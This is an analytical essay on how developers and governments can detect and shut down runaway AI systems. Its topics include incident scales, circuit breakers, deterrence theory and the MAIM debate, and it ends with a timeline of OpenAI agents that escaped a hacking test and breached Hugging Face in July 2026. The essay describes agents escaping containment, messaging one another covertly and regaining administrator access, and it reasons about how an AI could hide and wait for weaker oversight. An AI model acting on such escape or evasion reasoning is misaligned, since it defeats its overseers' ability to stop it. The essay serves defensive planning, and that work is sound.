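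In September 2025, China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued an emergency response guide for generative AI services that grades individual incidents. According to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025), the guide sorts incidents into ten categories, such as data leaks and cyberattacks, and ranks each incident by the importance of the affected services and data, the business losses and the harm to society. There are four levels, which an earlier draft called particularly severe, severe, moderate and general, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on TC260 guide on generated artificial intelligence service security emergency*.

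The TC260 guide also requires providers to prepare measures for each category and level of incident, and to report higher-level incidents immediately and the others routinely, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security*. However, the level depends largely on losses, which may become clear only after the best time to act has passed. The guide covers early warning separately, through monitoring and automatic alerts.

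A third kind of scale grades a model's abilities before anything goes wrong. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes one that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI published in July 2025. A model that approaches a "yellow line" in tests for dangerous abilities needs stronger protection and more oversight. Crossing a "red line" can lead to limits on its further development or release. These test results can come weeks before a launch, which is enough warning for even a cold standby, but they don't help when an ordinary model malfunctions.

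### Circuit breakers and escalation

The evidence threshold defines when to act, but the people who act may not have time to apply it. Gruetzemacher argues that whether a response should be automatic depends on the kind of loss of control. In an accidental case, no system is working against its operators. For example, several AI systems might react to one another faster than people can follow, and disconnecting them stops the problem. In an adversarial case, a system deliberately undermines human control and adapts to whatever its operators try.

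For accidents, he recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic limits that engineers set up in advance and can quickly reset, like the mechanisms that shut down a nuclear reactor when a reading passes its limit. For adversarial cases, he recommends escalation, in which each harsher step needs approval from a higher authority and stays in force until someone verifies that it worked. His three classes of response apply to both accidents and adversarial cases.

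| Class | Circuit breakers for accidents | Escalation against an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 0: at most one data center | Automatic kill switches, isolated environments, points where a person must approve | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using other AI systems against them |
| 1: restrictions on critical infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, dividing up national networks, emergency limits on computing | Cutting networks, denying access to computing, a coordinated international response |
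| 2: widespread shutdown | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, cutting links across borders | Shutting down power and production |

Chatham House, a London think tank, uses the term "circuit breaker" more narrowly, for a mechanism that trips when a model produces certain output, such as help with a chemical attack.

Gruetzemacher acknowledges that some incidents fall between the two types, and the July incident would have been hard to classify while it was happening. Hundreds of agents coordinated in a way nobody planned, which matches his description of an accident. But they also left their test environment and broke into another company, which looks more like the work of an adversary. Until OpenAI recognized the agents as its own, human hackers would also have been a reasonable guess.

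An operator that mistakes an adversary for an accident resets the circuit breaker after an hour, and the system carries on, perhaps having learned where the limit is. An operator that makes the opposite mistake waits for approval while the damage spreads at machine speed.

In a Class 0 response, the operator can act before deciding whether it faces an accident or an adversary. It can cut the agents off automatically, as it would in an accident, and then keep them off until someone has verified the cause, as it would with an adversary. This lengthens the outage when the incident turns out to be harmless. Suppose a quick reset takes one hour and verification takes 72, each hour of outage does 0.1 units of harm, and a premature reset would let an adversary do 1,000 units. The extra 71 hours do about 7 units of harm, so verification is worthwhile if the chance of an adversary is more than about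 0.7 percent. A lower estimate would be hard to justify in the first hours of an incident like the one in July.

A Class 1 or Class 2 response is harder because the automatic step can do great damage. Gruetzemacher would allow circuit breakers for Class 2 only with extreme thresholds, in case an incident has already destroyed people's ability to respond. He also wants every breaker to disconnect the system if the breaker itself is compromised. This applies the default-off principle and carries the same risk of false activations.

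### The color scale that stayed up

The United States introduced its color-coded terrorism scale in 2002, after the September 11 attacks. The government changed the level 17 times by 2006 but never lowered it to either of the two lowest levels, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Panel to Homeland Security*. The level then stopped changing, and in November 2010 the Department of Homeland Security's *Homeland Security Advisory System* web page still showed the country at "elevated" and air travel at orange, one step higher. The government abandoned the colors in 2011.

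If the readiness level is the same every day, people who check it can't learn whether today's risk is unusual. The Heritage Foundation's *National Terrorism Threat Level* argues that constant terrorism warnings desensitized the public and made the threat scale lose credibility.

A government task force reviewed the scale in 2009. Fran Townsend, one of its leaders, said that the level goes up "but it doesn't necessarily have a system for going down", according to the Homeland Security Advisory Council's *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009* (2009). Incentives probably made this worse, because an official who lowers the level may get the blame for the next attack, while the burden of leaving it up is spread over millions of people.

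Townsend also reported that the scale had worked reasonably well for police, firefighters and other first responders, because they and the department knew fairly well what to expect from each other. It failed mostly with the public. The task force split evenly on whether to keep a graded scale, but it agreed that a future scale would need fewer levels, alerts for particular regions or industries, and advice on what to do.

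An AI company could repeat most of these mistakes. If it raises readiness after one alarming test and never lowers it, its engineers will come to treat the higher level as normal, and it will have no way to tell them when the risk is higher than usual. The company can limit the problem by raising readiness only for the model or customer involved.

### The circuit breaker that lasted four days

China's stock market circuit breaker failed much faster. It took effect on January 1, 2016, after a crash the previous summer. Trading stopped for 15 minutes if an index of 300 large stocks moved 5 percent from its previous close, and for the day if it moved 7 percent.

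*Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, by Jian, Zhu and colleagues, gives the timeline. On January 4, the first trading day, the index reached the 5 percent limit at 1:12 p.m. Trading resumed 15 minutes later, and by 1:33 the index had reached 7 percent. On January 7, the index hit the first limit at 9:42 a.m., 12 minutes after the market opened. It hit the second at 9:58, about a minute after trading resumed. The regulator suspended the breaker from the next day. The market had lost more than 10 percent of its value in four trading days.

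The limits were too low for such a volatile market. BOFIT (2016), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, noted that they would have stopped trading 20 times during the previous summer. Analysts quoted in Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) also thought the limits were too close together.

The breaker may also have caused some of the selling it was supposed to calm. Traders who fear being trapped by a halt have a reason to sell before it comes, which pushes the price toward the limit. Economists call this the magnet effect. Jian and colleagues found that sudden price jumps became more likely as the index neared the limit. They found no such increase in a period without the breaker, even though the index also moved far enough to have tripped it. They found no magnet effect in the general price trend or ordinary volatility.

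This evidence comes from two bad days in one market, and studies of other markets disagree about whether the effect exists. China's regulator said the breaker was not the main reason for the slump but had done more harm than good.

AI developers can draw two lessons from the case. Before installing an automatic limit, a developer can check past records to see how often the limit would have tripped. If a proposed limit on agents' outgoing traffic would have stopped the service 20 times last summer when nothing was wrong, it is too low. Two limits also need enough time between them for people to act on the first, as the warning-time condition requires. On January 7, traders and regulators had about a minute of trading between the end of the first halt and the start of the second.

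Customers could cause a magnet effect of their own. If they hear that a provider may suspend a model, they may rush to finish their work on it, and the rush could trip a breaker that responds to heavy use. An adversarial system could have a stronger reason to hurry. Gruetzemacher warns that a system that knows its operators will soon replace it may take significant risks, and an approaching shutdown might have the same effect. Some steps are therefore better taken without an announcement, and the first step should restrict the system enough that it gains little by rushing.

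### Expiry dates

The American task force proposed that a raised alert should fall back within 15 days "unless credible intelligence shows a reason to keep it elevated", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Terror probe*. Officials would then have to justify keeping the alert raised, because lowering it would be the default.

The evidence threshold gives a rough idea of how long an alert should last. Suppose a single alarm with a ratio of 95 raised the level, and a real emergency would produce another sign of trouble on half of all days. Each quiet day then roughly halves the ratio, so after seven quiet days it falls below 1 and the evidence no longer supports staying on alert. If each further sign restarts the seven-day count, the level stays up during a real emergency and comes down after a false alarm.

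An expiry date also limits the cost of a raised level. Three alerts a year that last 15 days each take up 12 percent of the year, close to the tenth assumed in the cost model. If nobody ends the third alert, the company keeps a hot standby running from then on. Routine extensions could have the same result, so each one should require new evidence and approval from someone more senior than the previous approver.

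Quiet days are weaker evidence that the danger has passed when the threat is an adversary. If a system can lie dormant, a quiet day is almost as likely when the system is present as when it is absent, so each one barely lowers the odds that it is present. The company then has to search for the system, because waiting will not show whether it is there.

### Who may raise a level and who may lower it

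Since raising readiness needs little evidence and causes little disruption, one duty officer should be able to do it alone, with no penalty if nothing turns out to be wrong. A full shutdown needs more evidence, so a second person's judgment is worth a few minutes' delay if the harm is not growing too fast. What happens by default matters as much as who decides, because in a confused situation nobody will most likely make a decision.

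| Decision | Who can make it | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|
| Raise readiness | Any duty officer | Readiness stays where it is |
| Keep readiness up after the expiry date | A senior manager with new evidence | Readiness falls |
| Cut off one agent or customer | An automatic limit or any duty officer | The limit acts on its own |
| Shut down a whole model | Two authorized people, or one if the other can't be reached within minutes | The model keeps running |
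| Restart after a shutdown | The head of safety and someone who doesn't answer for revenue | The system stays off |

*Illustration for a developer of AI models.*

The weak point is the shutdown of a whole model, because a possibly dangerous system keeps running while people are undecided. A developer could have the model stop automatically if no one responds within a set time to an alarm above a certain threshold.

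Chatham House recommends that governments have emergency powers that take effect automatically when predefined conditions are met, including the power to temporarily restrict AI operations. It also recommends judicial limits and strict transparency to prevent officials from misusing these powers. Automatic powers avoid a slow debate, but a government also has to write down when they end, or they may stay in force as the color scale did.

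### Conditions for a restart

A raised readiness level should expire on a fixed date, but a shutdown should not. On January 7, 2016, China's stock market reopened automatically after a 15-minute halt, although nothing had changed for the sellers, and trading lasted about a minute before it was halted again. An AI system that restarts on a timer may also have to be shut down again soon if nobody has fixed what went wrong.

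Gruetzemacher therefore puts a separate stage, threat neutralization, between containment and recovery. After an accident, this may only mean switching off the mechanism the systems used to coordinate. After an adversarial incident, it means finding any surviving copies of the systems before lifting the restrictions. A single developer could reasonably require that, before restrictions are lifted, its engineers can explain the cause, have replaced every credential the system could have used, and have shown that the monitors would catch a repeat.

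Engineers can never be certain that no copy survives, so they also need a rule for when to stop looking. Suppose another day offline does 5 units of harm, and restarting with a hidden copy still active would do 1,000. Another day of searching is worthwhile only if it is likely to cut the chance of a hidden copy by more than half a percentage point. A day early in the search might cut it by far more than that, but later days will cut it by less, especially if the engineers keep running the same checks.

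The restart can also be partial. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting systems in a "safe mode" for diagnostics, and that AI data centers may benefit from a safe mode designed for loss of control. A developer might first run the model on a few isolated machines, without internet access or customers, and then readmit customers in groups while the fallback continues to serve the rest. The developer should keep its readiness high throughout, because the hours after a restart are among the few times when it knows in advance that it may need to shut the model down again.

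## Deterrence, and where it conflicts with reliability

An emergency shutdown capacity can be useful even if nobody ever uses it. A developer or government that expects others to stop a dangerous project may decide not to start it, and some researchers think an AI system could be deterred in the same way. *Deterrence and Defense* (Snyder, 1961) distinguishes deterrence, which influences what an opponent intends to do, from defense, which reduces the opponent's ability to do damage. A shutdown switch that nobody knows about provides defense but no deterrence, while a fake switch provides no defense and deters only until someone discovers that it is fake.

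### Denial and punishment

There are two ways to deter. Deterrence by denial convinces opponents that an attempt would fail, while deterrence by punishment convinces them that it would do them more harm than good even if it succeeded. When Snyder was writing, denial mostly meant having enough troops to hold territory, and punishment meant nuclear weapons.

Yamashita compares deterrence by punishment with deterrence by denial in *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*. Punishment threatens more damage than denial, but the threat is harder to believe because a country would hesitate to start a nuclear exchange in which it would suffer too.

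Switching off an AI system deters mainly by denial, because it stops whatever the system or its owner was trying to do. It also deters by punishment if the owner loses more than the forbidden project, for example when regulators take a developer's whole service offline.

A shutdown capacity might deter developers, rival states and AI systems. A developer tempted to skip safety tests to release a model earlier might be deterred by the revenue it would lose in a shutdown. A rival state is harder to deter because no government can order a shutdown in another country. A government would need an agreement that allows inspections, or the means to sabotage the other country's data centers. An AI system has no revenue and pays no fines, so it can probably be deterred only by denial (the expectation that its attempt would fail), if at all.

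### The deterrence condition

Let G be what a violator gains and L what it loses if someone shuts it down. The shutdown happens only if someone detects the violation, responds in time and has a switch that works. If d, t and w are the chances of these three things, each given that the ones before it have happened, deterrence holds when

G < L × d × t × w

The last factor, w, is one minus the probability of failure on demand.

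| Arrangement | Detection (d) | Response in time (t) | Switch works (w) | Chance of a shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot standby | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Cold standby | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.11 |

*Invented example.*

A hot standby deters a developer from skipping its tests for a $50 million gain if a shutdown would cost the developer more than $73 million. With a cold standby, the shutdown would have to cost almost $450 million.

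Most of the difference between the hot and cold standbys comes from speed. If the cold standby's staff responded in time as often as the hot standby's, the chance of a shutdown would rise from 0.11 to 0.50. Giving them the better switch instead would raise it only to 0.15. Better detection would help the hot standby more than a better switch would. Detecting 95 percent of violations would raise its chance of a shutdown to 0.81, compared with 0.72 for a perfect switch.

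This condition assumes that the violator keeps the gain even after the shutdown. Yamashita presents a formula by the political scientist Alexander George in which an aggressor gets the benefit only if nobody retaliates. If q is the overall chance of a shutdown, the equivalent condition here is

(1 − q) × G < q × L

With denial, a hot standby deters any violation whose gain is less than 2.2 times the loss, compared with 0.68 times without it. For a cold standby, the figure rises only from 0.11 to 0.13. Denial therefore adds much more deterrence when the shutdown usually comes in time than when it usually comes too late.

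A graded arrangement falls in between. If warnings bring it to the hot level in time for 70 percent of violations, as in the earlier cost model, the overall chance of a shutdown is about 0.51. But a violator who knows how to avoid causing a warning faces only a 0.11 chance, the same as under cold standby.

All these probabilities have to be the violator's own estimates, because deterrence depends on what the violator believes. Deterrence also requires someone to choose to commit the violation. Nobody at OpenAI decided that its agents should attack Hugging Face in July 2026, so there was no decision for a threat to deter. A threat might still have made the company more careful about the test.

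Reliability depends on the real probabilities instead. Some measures that make a threat more convincing also make the shutdown less reliable or more likely to happen by mistake.

### Publicity

A threat can deter only people who know about it. To convince them, a developer has to show them evidence, such as a diagram of the controls or a public drill. An adversary can use the same evidence to work out what to disable. If so, publicity makes a shutdown more convincing but less reliable.

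In the example, outsiders who know nothing about the hot standby might put the chance of being stopped at 0.3. The developer then publishes the details, and a capable adversary uses them to reduce the chance that the switch works from 0.95 to 0.6, which lowers the overall chance of a shutdown from 0.68 to 0.43. The adversary is more deterred than before, because 0.43 is higher than its old guess, but if it attacks anyway, the developer is less likely to stop it. The chance of shutting down an ordinary malfunction is still 0.68.

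The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that convincing people requires revealing the details. A developer can publish the time to a confirmed stop in its last unannounced drill and have an outside auditor vouch for it, while keeping the access codes and duty officers' names secret. Some switches are also nearly as secure when people know about them. A circuit breaker that a guard operates by hand in a locked room is about as hard to reach after an article describes it as before.

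The conflict is much worse for a switch that depends on secrecy. A state might plan to stop a rival's AI project by exploiting a flaw in the project's data center software. If the state proves it can do this, the rival will look for the flaw and repair it.

### Automatic triggers

A violator may doubt that officials will dare to act. The United States had the same problem in Europe during the Cold War. One solution Snyder describes was to station American troops at the border as a tripwire. They were too few to stop a Soviet invasion, but an attack on them would have made it very hard for the United States to stay out of the war.

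An automatic shutdown removes the hesitation because nobody has to decide. If it always responded in time, the hot standby's chance of a shutdown would rise from 0.68 to 0.76, and the cold standby's from 0.11 to 0.56. But the trigger would also act on false alarms, about four a year with the single monitor in the earlier voting example. It would add a lot of deterrence for a developer with slow staff, but little for one whose staff already respond within minutes.

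False activations can also weaken the threat. After repeated unnecessary outages, managers may raise the threshold or disconnect the trigger, and a violator might provoke false alarms until they do. A severe response makes this more likely, because each false activation does more damage.

A developer can avoid much of the conflict by automating only the mildest step, such as cutting off one agent's internet access, and leaving staff to decide on anything harsher. A false activation then inconveniences one customer, but a violator still has to expect an immediate response. The mild step has to contain the system until staff act, which it may not do if the violator controls many agents under different accounts.

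### Penalties and incident reports

Penalties such as the fines in the AI Kill Switch Act increase the loss in the deterrence condition. A regulator can also impose a fine months after an incident, so a quick response isn't necessary. But the regulator has to find out about the incident, and developers often know about one long before anyone else does. If reporting an incident leads to a large fine, a developer has a reason to keep quiet.

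A larger fine can deter less if it discourages developers from reporting violations. Suppose regulators learn of 80 percent of violations when developers report freely, but only 50 percent when regulators have to find them on their own. A fine of $100 million then has an expected cost of $80 million. If the regulator increases it to $150 million and developers stop reporting, the expected cost falls to $75 million. Emergency staff also lose the early notice that would have let them stop the system sooner.

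The conflict arises only if regulators charge the same fine whether or not the developer reports the violation. They can instead charge less for reported violations. Suppose regulators find half of the violations that developers conceal, and the fine for concealment is $100 million. Concealment then costs $50 million on average, so reporting is cheaper if its fine is anything below that. At $49 million, the developer expects to pay almost as much as it would by concealing the violation, so the discount weakens deterrence very little, and regulators learn about every violation.

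American aviation works on a similar principle. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential program run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty. They still face penalties for accidents and for deliberate violations, which people would feel free to commit if they were promised leniency. An AI regulator would have to draw the same line, which may be hard when a company has knowingly run a risky test and then lost control by accident.

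A company may conceal an incident to avoid lawsuits or the loss of customers, as well as fines. Regulators can keep some reports confidential, but that would conflict with the publicity that deterrence requires.

### Waking a dormant capacity

Outsiders may notice a cold standby being reactivated, for example when a government recalls its disconnection team or a network company cancels its engineers' leave. A violator that notices, and expects to be worse off once the work is finished, has a reason to act first. In the example, its chance of getting away with a violation falls from 89 percent while the standby is cold to 32 percent once it is hot.

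Nuclear strategists have argued about this problem for decades. In 1997, Bruce Blair, Harold Feiveson and Frank von Hippel proposed in Scientific American that the United States and Russia take their missiles off hair-trigger alert. Both countries kept missiles ready to launch within minutes. In January 1995, Russian radar operators had briefly mistaken a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American attack. If crews had to reinstall warheads or other parts before a launch, there would be time to discover that an alarm was false.

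The main objection to lower alert levels is that in a crisis, each country would want to put its missiles back on alert and would see the other doing the same. The US government's 2010 Nuclear Posture Review rejected lower alert levels partly because an adversary might attack before the United States had finished raising them again. Supporters can answer that an early attack gains little if some weapons, such as those on submarines at sea, would survive it.

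The economist Thomas Schelling took the objection further in a 2009 essay for the journal Daedalus on a world without nuclear weapons. He expected that a dozen or so countries would keep plans to rebuild their weapons quickly and to strike the others' factories first. In any serious crisis, they would race to rearm, and the country that finished first could threaten or attack the rest. Schelling thought such a world might be more tense than one in which several countries already had nuclear weapons.

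The comparison with missiles is limited because a switch that stops an AI system does not usually threaten anyone else's switch. Missiles can destroy each other, so it matters a great deal who fires first. Most developers also could not do much with a few days' notice that regulators were preparing a shutdown. The comparison fits better when two governments could each sabotage the other's AI projects, or when an AI system that already intended to escape learns that its operators are preparing to contain it.

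Three measures would reduce the danger. A government can recall the team for exercises so often that outsiders learn little from another recall. It can keep the slow preparations in place permanently, which saves time and gives outsiders less to notice. It can also keep a small part of the capacity hot, as with the submarines, so that acting early gains less. An automatic limit on what agents may do is one example.

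### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The best-known proposal for deterring rival states relies on the threat of sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could dominate every other state, and that it might also lose control of the system and endanger everyone. In their view, rivals would sabotage the project before either could happen, and a state that expected this would not attempt it. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War.

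A state's responses would escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and, if necessary, to physical attacks on data centers or threats of broader hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues want the readiness to do this to be "common knowledge", since secret readiness deters nobody. They also recommend developing ways to inspect AI projects and building data centers far from cities, so that an attack would spare civilians. A state could try to put its project in a hardened site, but rivals could sabotage the site during construction.

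Unlike nuclear deterrence, MAIM threatens action before the other side has attacked. Critics have compared it unfavorably with nuclear deterrence, in which each side can retaliate reliably and knows who attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that MAIM needs neither retaliation nor knowledge of the attacker, because a state that expects its project to fail has a reason not to start, whoever causes the failure.

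AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that countries can count each other's chips and data centers but may miss a better algorithm. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials when it released its R1 model in January 2025, even though the United States had been watching China's AI industry for years. A country could also raise a false alarm, for example by concluding that another country is racing to superintelligence when it is buying chips for a national cloud service.

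States must also decide what to look for. Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without human involvement. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that AI systems will speed up researchers' work gradually, so a state could approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. It also calls the plan to demand inspections under threat of sabotage circular, because a state would need those inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

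Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. But a vague line is dangerous for AI projects because two governments could disagree for months about whether a project had become an intelligence recursion, whereas everyone would notice a power failure.

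MIRI notes that some people think an intelligence recursion could go too quickly for rivals to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja address a version of this objection in which the recursion takes days to weeks, and they say that most projections give months to years. They add that inspections could support an earlier line for intervention if waiting for a recursion proved too late. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, when advanced chips are made or concentrated in large data centers. That would be easier to monitor and leave more time to respond, but it would delay many harmless uses of AI.

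MIRI expects sabotage to delay a project, not end it, because developers monitor training closely and can go back to a saved copy if someone interferes. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. In tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, and both projects continued more slowly. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons.

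Hendrycks and Khoja consider frontier projects more fragile than this. The data centers cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that developers can't easily put them underground. Most laboratories have weak security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A delay may also be enough for MAIM, because Hendrycks and Khoja want it to hold for only a few years, until countries have built a verification system.

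That answer is reasonable if the threatened state agrees to negotiate during the delay. If it uses the time to protect its data centers instead, each round of sabotage makes the next one harder.

The largest difficulty with deterrence by sabotage may be how much a state could gain if its project succeeded. Iskander Rehman and two colleagues at RAND, including Mazarr, point out that a state loses its project whether it gives it up or a rival destroys it, so the threat adds little reason to stop. If success were worth 100 times what the project cost, and failure cost only the project, the attempt would be worthwhile on average unless sabotage succeeded about 99 percent of the time or more. MIRI notes that cautious leaders might give up sooner, but it concludes that sabotage alone is probably too weak a deterrent. A state would then have to threaten other things its rival values, which is deterrence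 by punishment and carries a higher risk of war.

Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any state would race at all costs if it expected a strong response. Even if one did, they argue, MAIM would slow it down, because the state would have to spend money on protection instead of research. Rivals could also reserve the harshest sabotage for the most dangerous methods, giving the state a reason to choose safer ones. The claim that MAIM would slow a state down is more modest and easier to defend than the claim that no state would dare to try.

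AI Frontiers describes a spiral in which each country expects to be attacked as it approaches superintelligence, and so attacks first. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja say that these dangers come from the race, and that agreed lines and gradual responses would reduce them. They are right that a fearful government might attack a rival's project even without a doctrine like MAIM. But under MAIM, governments would also prepare the means of attack and advertise them, which adds the problem of visible reactivation to existing fears. Hendrycks and Khoja would answer that intelligence agencies prepare such attacks anyway.

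Mazarr proposes almost the opposite. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI programs, while each hides, disperses and hardens its own. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment that would justify a war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends a more resilient AI industry as a way to deter conflict.

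MAIM depends on AI projects staying vulnerable, so better protection would undermine it. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), if projects came to resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would be left, and the situation would become dangerously unstable. Barnett and Scher describe a narrow range in which security is strong enough to keep terrorists and criminals from stealing a model, but weak enough for rival governments to watch the project and sabotage it.

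Both approaches have drawbacks for emergency shutdown. If a rival government can sabotage a data center, so can anyone else who obtains the same means of access. Hiding and dispersing data centers protects a country from sabotage, but its own officials would have more sites to reach when they wanted to stop a system. The country could compensate by equipping each site with controls that only its own officials can operate, although it would have to protect those controls as carefully as the model itself.

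### Deterring an AI system

The last possible target of deterrence is an AI system that might try to escape human control. Gruetzemacher claims that credible containment would discourage such an attempt. A system planning a takeover has to consider whether people would cut off its networks, computing and power. If people are ready to do so, the plan becomes more complicated and less certain to succeed, so the system may not try. He limits the claim to adversarial cases because deterrence can't prevent accidents, which are unplanned.

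The threat has to be believable, and Gruetzemacher doubts it would be today. A system might correctly guess that leaders would hesitate to do so much damage. The resilience he recommends would therefore also help deter a system that knew about it, because the system would have more reason to expect a response. In the deterrence condition, resilience raises the chance of a timely response without any change to the switch.

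Gruetzemacher argues that the threat of shutdown could deter an AI system, but presents no experiment that tests this. Deterrence requires a system that pursues a goal over time, estimates its chance of failure and changes its plan when that chance is too high. An AI system may not weigh threats as people do. It might give no weight to being switched off, or it might pursue its goal whatever the odds. Experiments in which models resist shutdown suggest that some systems react when they learn of a shutdown, but they do not show that the threat of one would restrain a system.

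Snyder's distinction between deterrence and defense provides a partial answer. A shutdown that works also stops a system that ignores threats, because defense doesn't depend on the opponent's reasoning. A developer that builds its switch for defense therefore loses nothing if the switch turns out not to deter the system. Accepting a weaker switch because it is expected to deter is a serious risk.

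A system that does calculate may respond by hiding and waiting for a better opportunity. With the invented numbers, an attempt succeeds 32 percent of the time against a hot standby and 89 percent against a cold one. A system that expects the developer to let its standby go cold should therefore wait if it thinks it has more than a 36 percent chance of still being able to act by then. In the meantime, the developer would see a well-behaved system and be tempted to save money by letting the standby go cold.

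The developer can make waiting less attractive by keeping the standby from decaying. If the AI system expects the chance of a shutdown to stay at 68 percent, it gains nothing from waiting for a colder standby, though it may still wait in the hope of gaining capability or access. While the system waits, the developer can study it and improve its monitors. After an attempt, operators could also keep restrictions in place indefinitely or replace the affected computers and networks. Gruetzemacher thinks this would come close to guaranteeing that no hidden copy could return, but that governments would be unlikely to pay for it unless the damage had already been extreme.

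Replacing models often would give a system less time to wait for a chance to act, but it could also weaken deterrence, because a system that expects to be replaced soon has little to lose by acting now. Developers should therefore have shutdown staff ready before they announce a replacement, and should not assume that a system that has behaved well for a year will do so in its last week.

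## How ready companies and governments are to shut down an AI system

Two companies had to stop AI systems at short notice in 2026. Anthropic withdrew two models in June after a government order. OpenAI stopped its own agents in July after they attacked Hugging Face, and had to deal with another escape in September. These cases are better evidence of readiness than written plans because they show how long each step took and what went wrong. Most government arrangements have no such record, so the wording of laws and bills is the main guide to how they would work.

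### From the first alert to the last running copy

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a technical report the company published the same day give a detailed timeline of the July incident that begins well before the attack.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team notices an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet without permission |
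| June 27 | A security monitor raises an alert, and on-call staff trace the activity to a test of hacking abilities but advise that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | After the agents overload a shared service, responders take it offline and revoke the agents' credentials |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again |
| July 11–13 | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
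| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that someone has attacked it |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19 | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack, informs Hugging Face and starts wider containment |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces its involvement |

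OpenAI made the connection nine days after the attack began and 23 days after the June 27 alert. The staff on call in June noticed the problem and could have recommended a stop, but they didn't think the evidence called for one. The late May observation never reached the people who needed it. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response on July 5 did not understand the significance of the agents' messages.

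Stopping the test on June 27 might only have delayed the attack. The responders interrupted the agents on July 5, but OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on July 7, and the agents were back on the internet on July 8. The company had fixed the faults it knew about without understanding what the agents were doing. A rule that nobody may restart a system until engineers can explain its behavior would probably have helped more in July than a faster shutdown.

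After the July 19 alert, OpenAI needed about a day to stop the active tests and begin containment, but finding every copy of the model took much longer. By July 23, staff had mistakenly reported that everything running on that family of models was shut down. On July 25, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model involved and of models derived from it. The confirmed stop came on July 29, ten days after the alert, when OpenAI shut down one more version that had been handling a small amount of traffic.

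In the first hours of July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 folders of software packages that the agents had used to exchange messages. Shutting down the model alone would have left both in place, and any other agent that found the accounts could have used them. On July 19, an agent running on a different model had used material left by earlier agents to regain administrator access.

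The main model was never public, so no customer lost service. The incident therefore shows how OpenAI stops an internal experiment, but little about how it would withdraw a model that millions of people were using.

### A pause unless the alarm is false

OpenAI has since changed what happens when its staff are unsure. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the new procedure:

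1. Software inspects the model's internal activity as it runs, and passes anything suspicious to more capable automated reviewers. They examine the model's reasoning and its use of tools.
2. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring detects something worrying.
3. If the system has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the alert pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour.
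4. If those teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

If everyone meets these targets, the test is paused within about an hour of detection. Under the new rule, a test stops unless somebody shows that the alarm is false. The June 27 test continued because nobody had shown that it was dangerous. The responders had found real activity behind the alert, so they could not have called it a false alarm. But the rule covers only the most severe alerts, and it's unclear whether OpenAI's monitors would have classified the June alert as one.

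In August, OpenAI was also working on a way to end a test automatically if the people it paged did not respond within a short time. Its longer-term aim is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Until those exist, a shutdown depends on people being awake and willing to interrupt a colleague's experiment.

OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from July to see whether its new monitoring would have made a difference. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the monitoring in the replay alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Even if the team had taken the full 30 minutes to decide, the pause would have come more than a day before the breach. The next incident will be a harder test, because OpenAI had studied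 the July events closely and used what it learned to improve its monitors' detection of that kind of behavior. An hour from escape to pause is also too slow for some attacks, such as an agent copying a hospital's records in 40 minutes.

In July, the coverage of OpenAI's monitoring was as much of a problem as its speed. OpenAI monitored many of its training runs and most of its employees' use of coding agents, but not the tests in which the incident began. It now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the commercial model that played a smaller part in the attack, can use tools during tests or reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). For the more capable Astra models, it requires monitoring of any use with tools.

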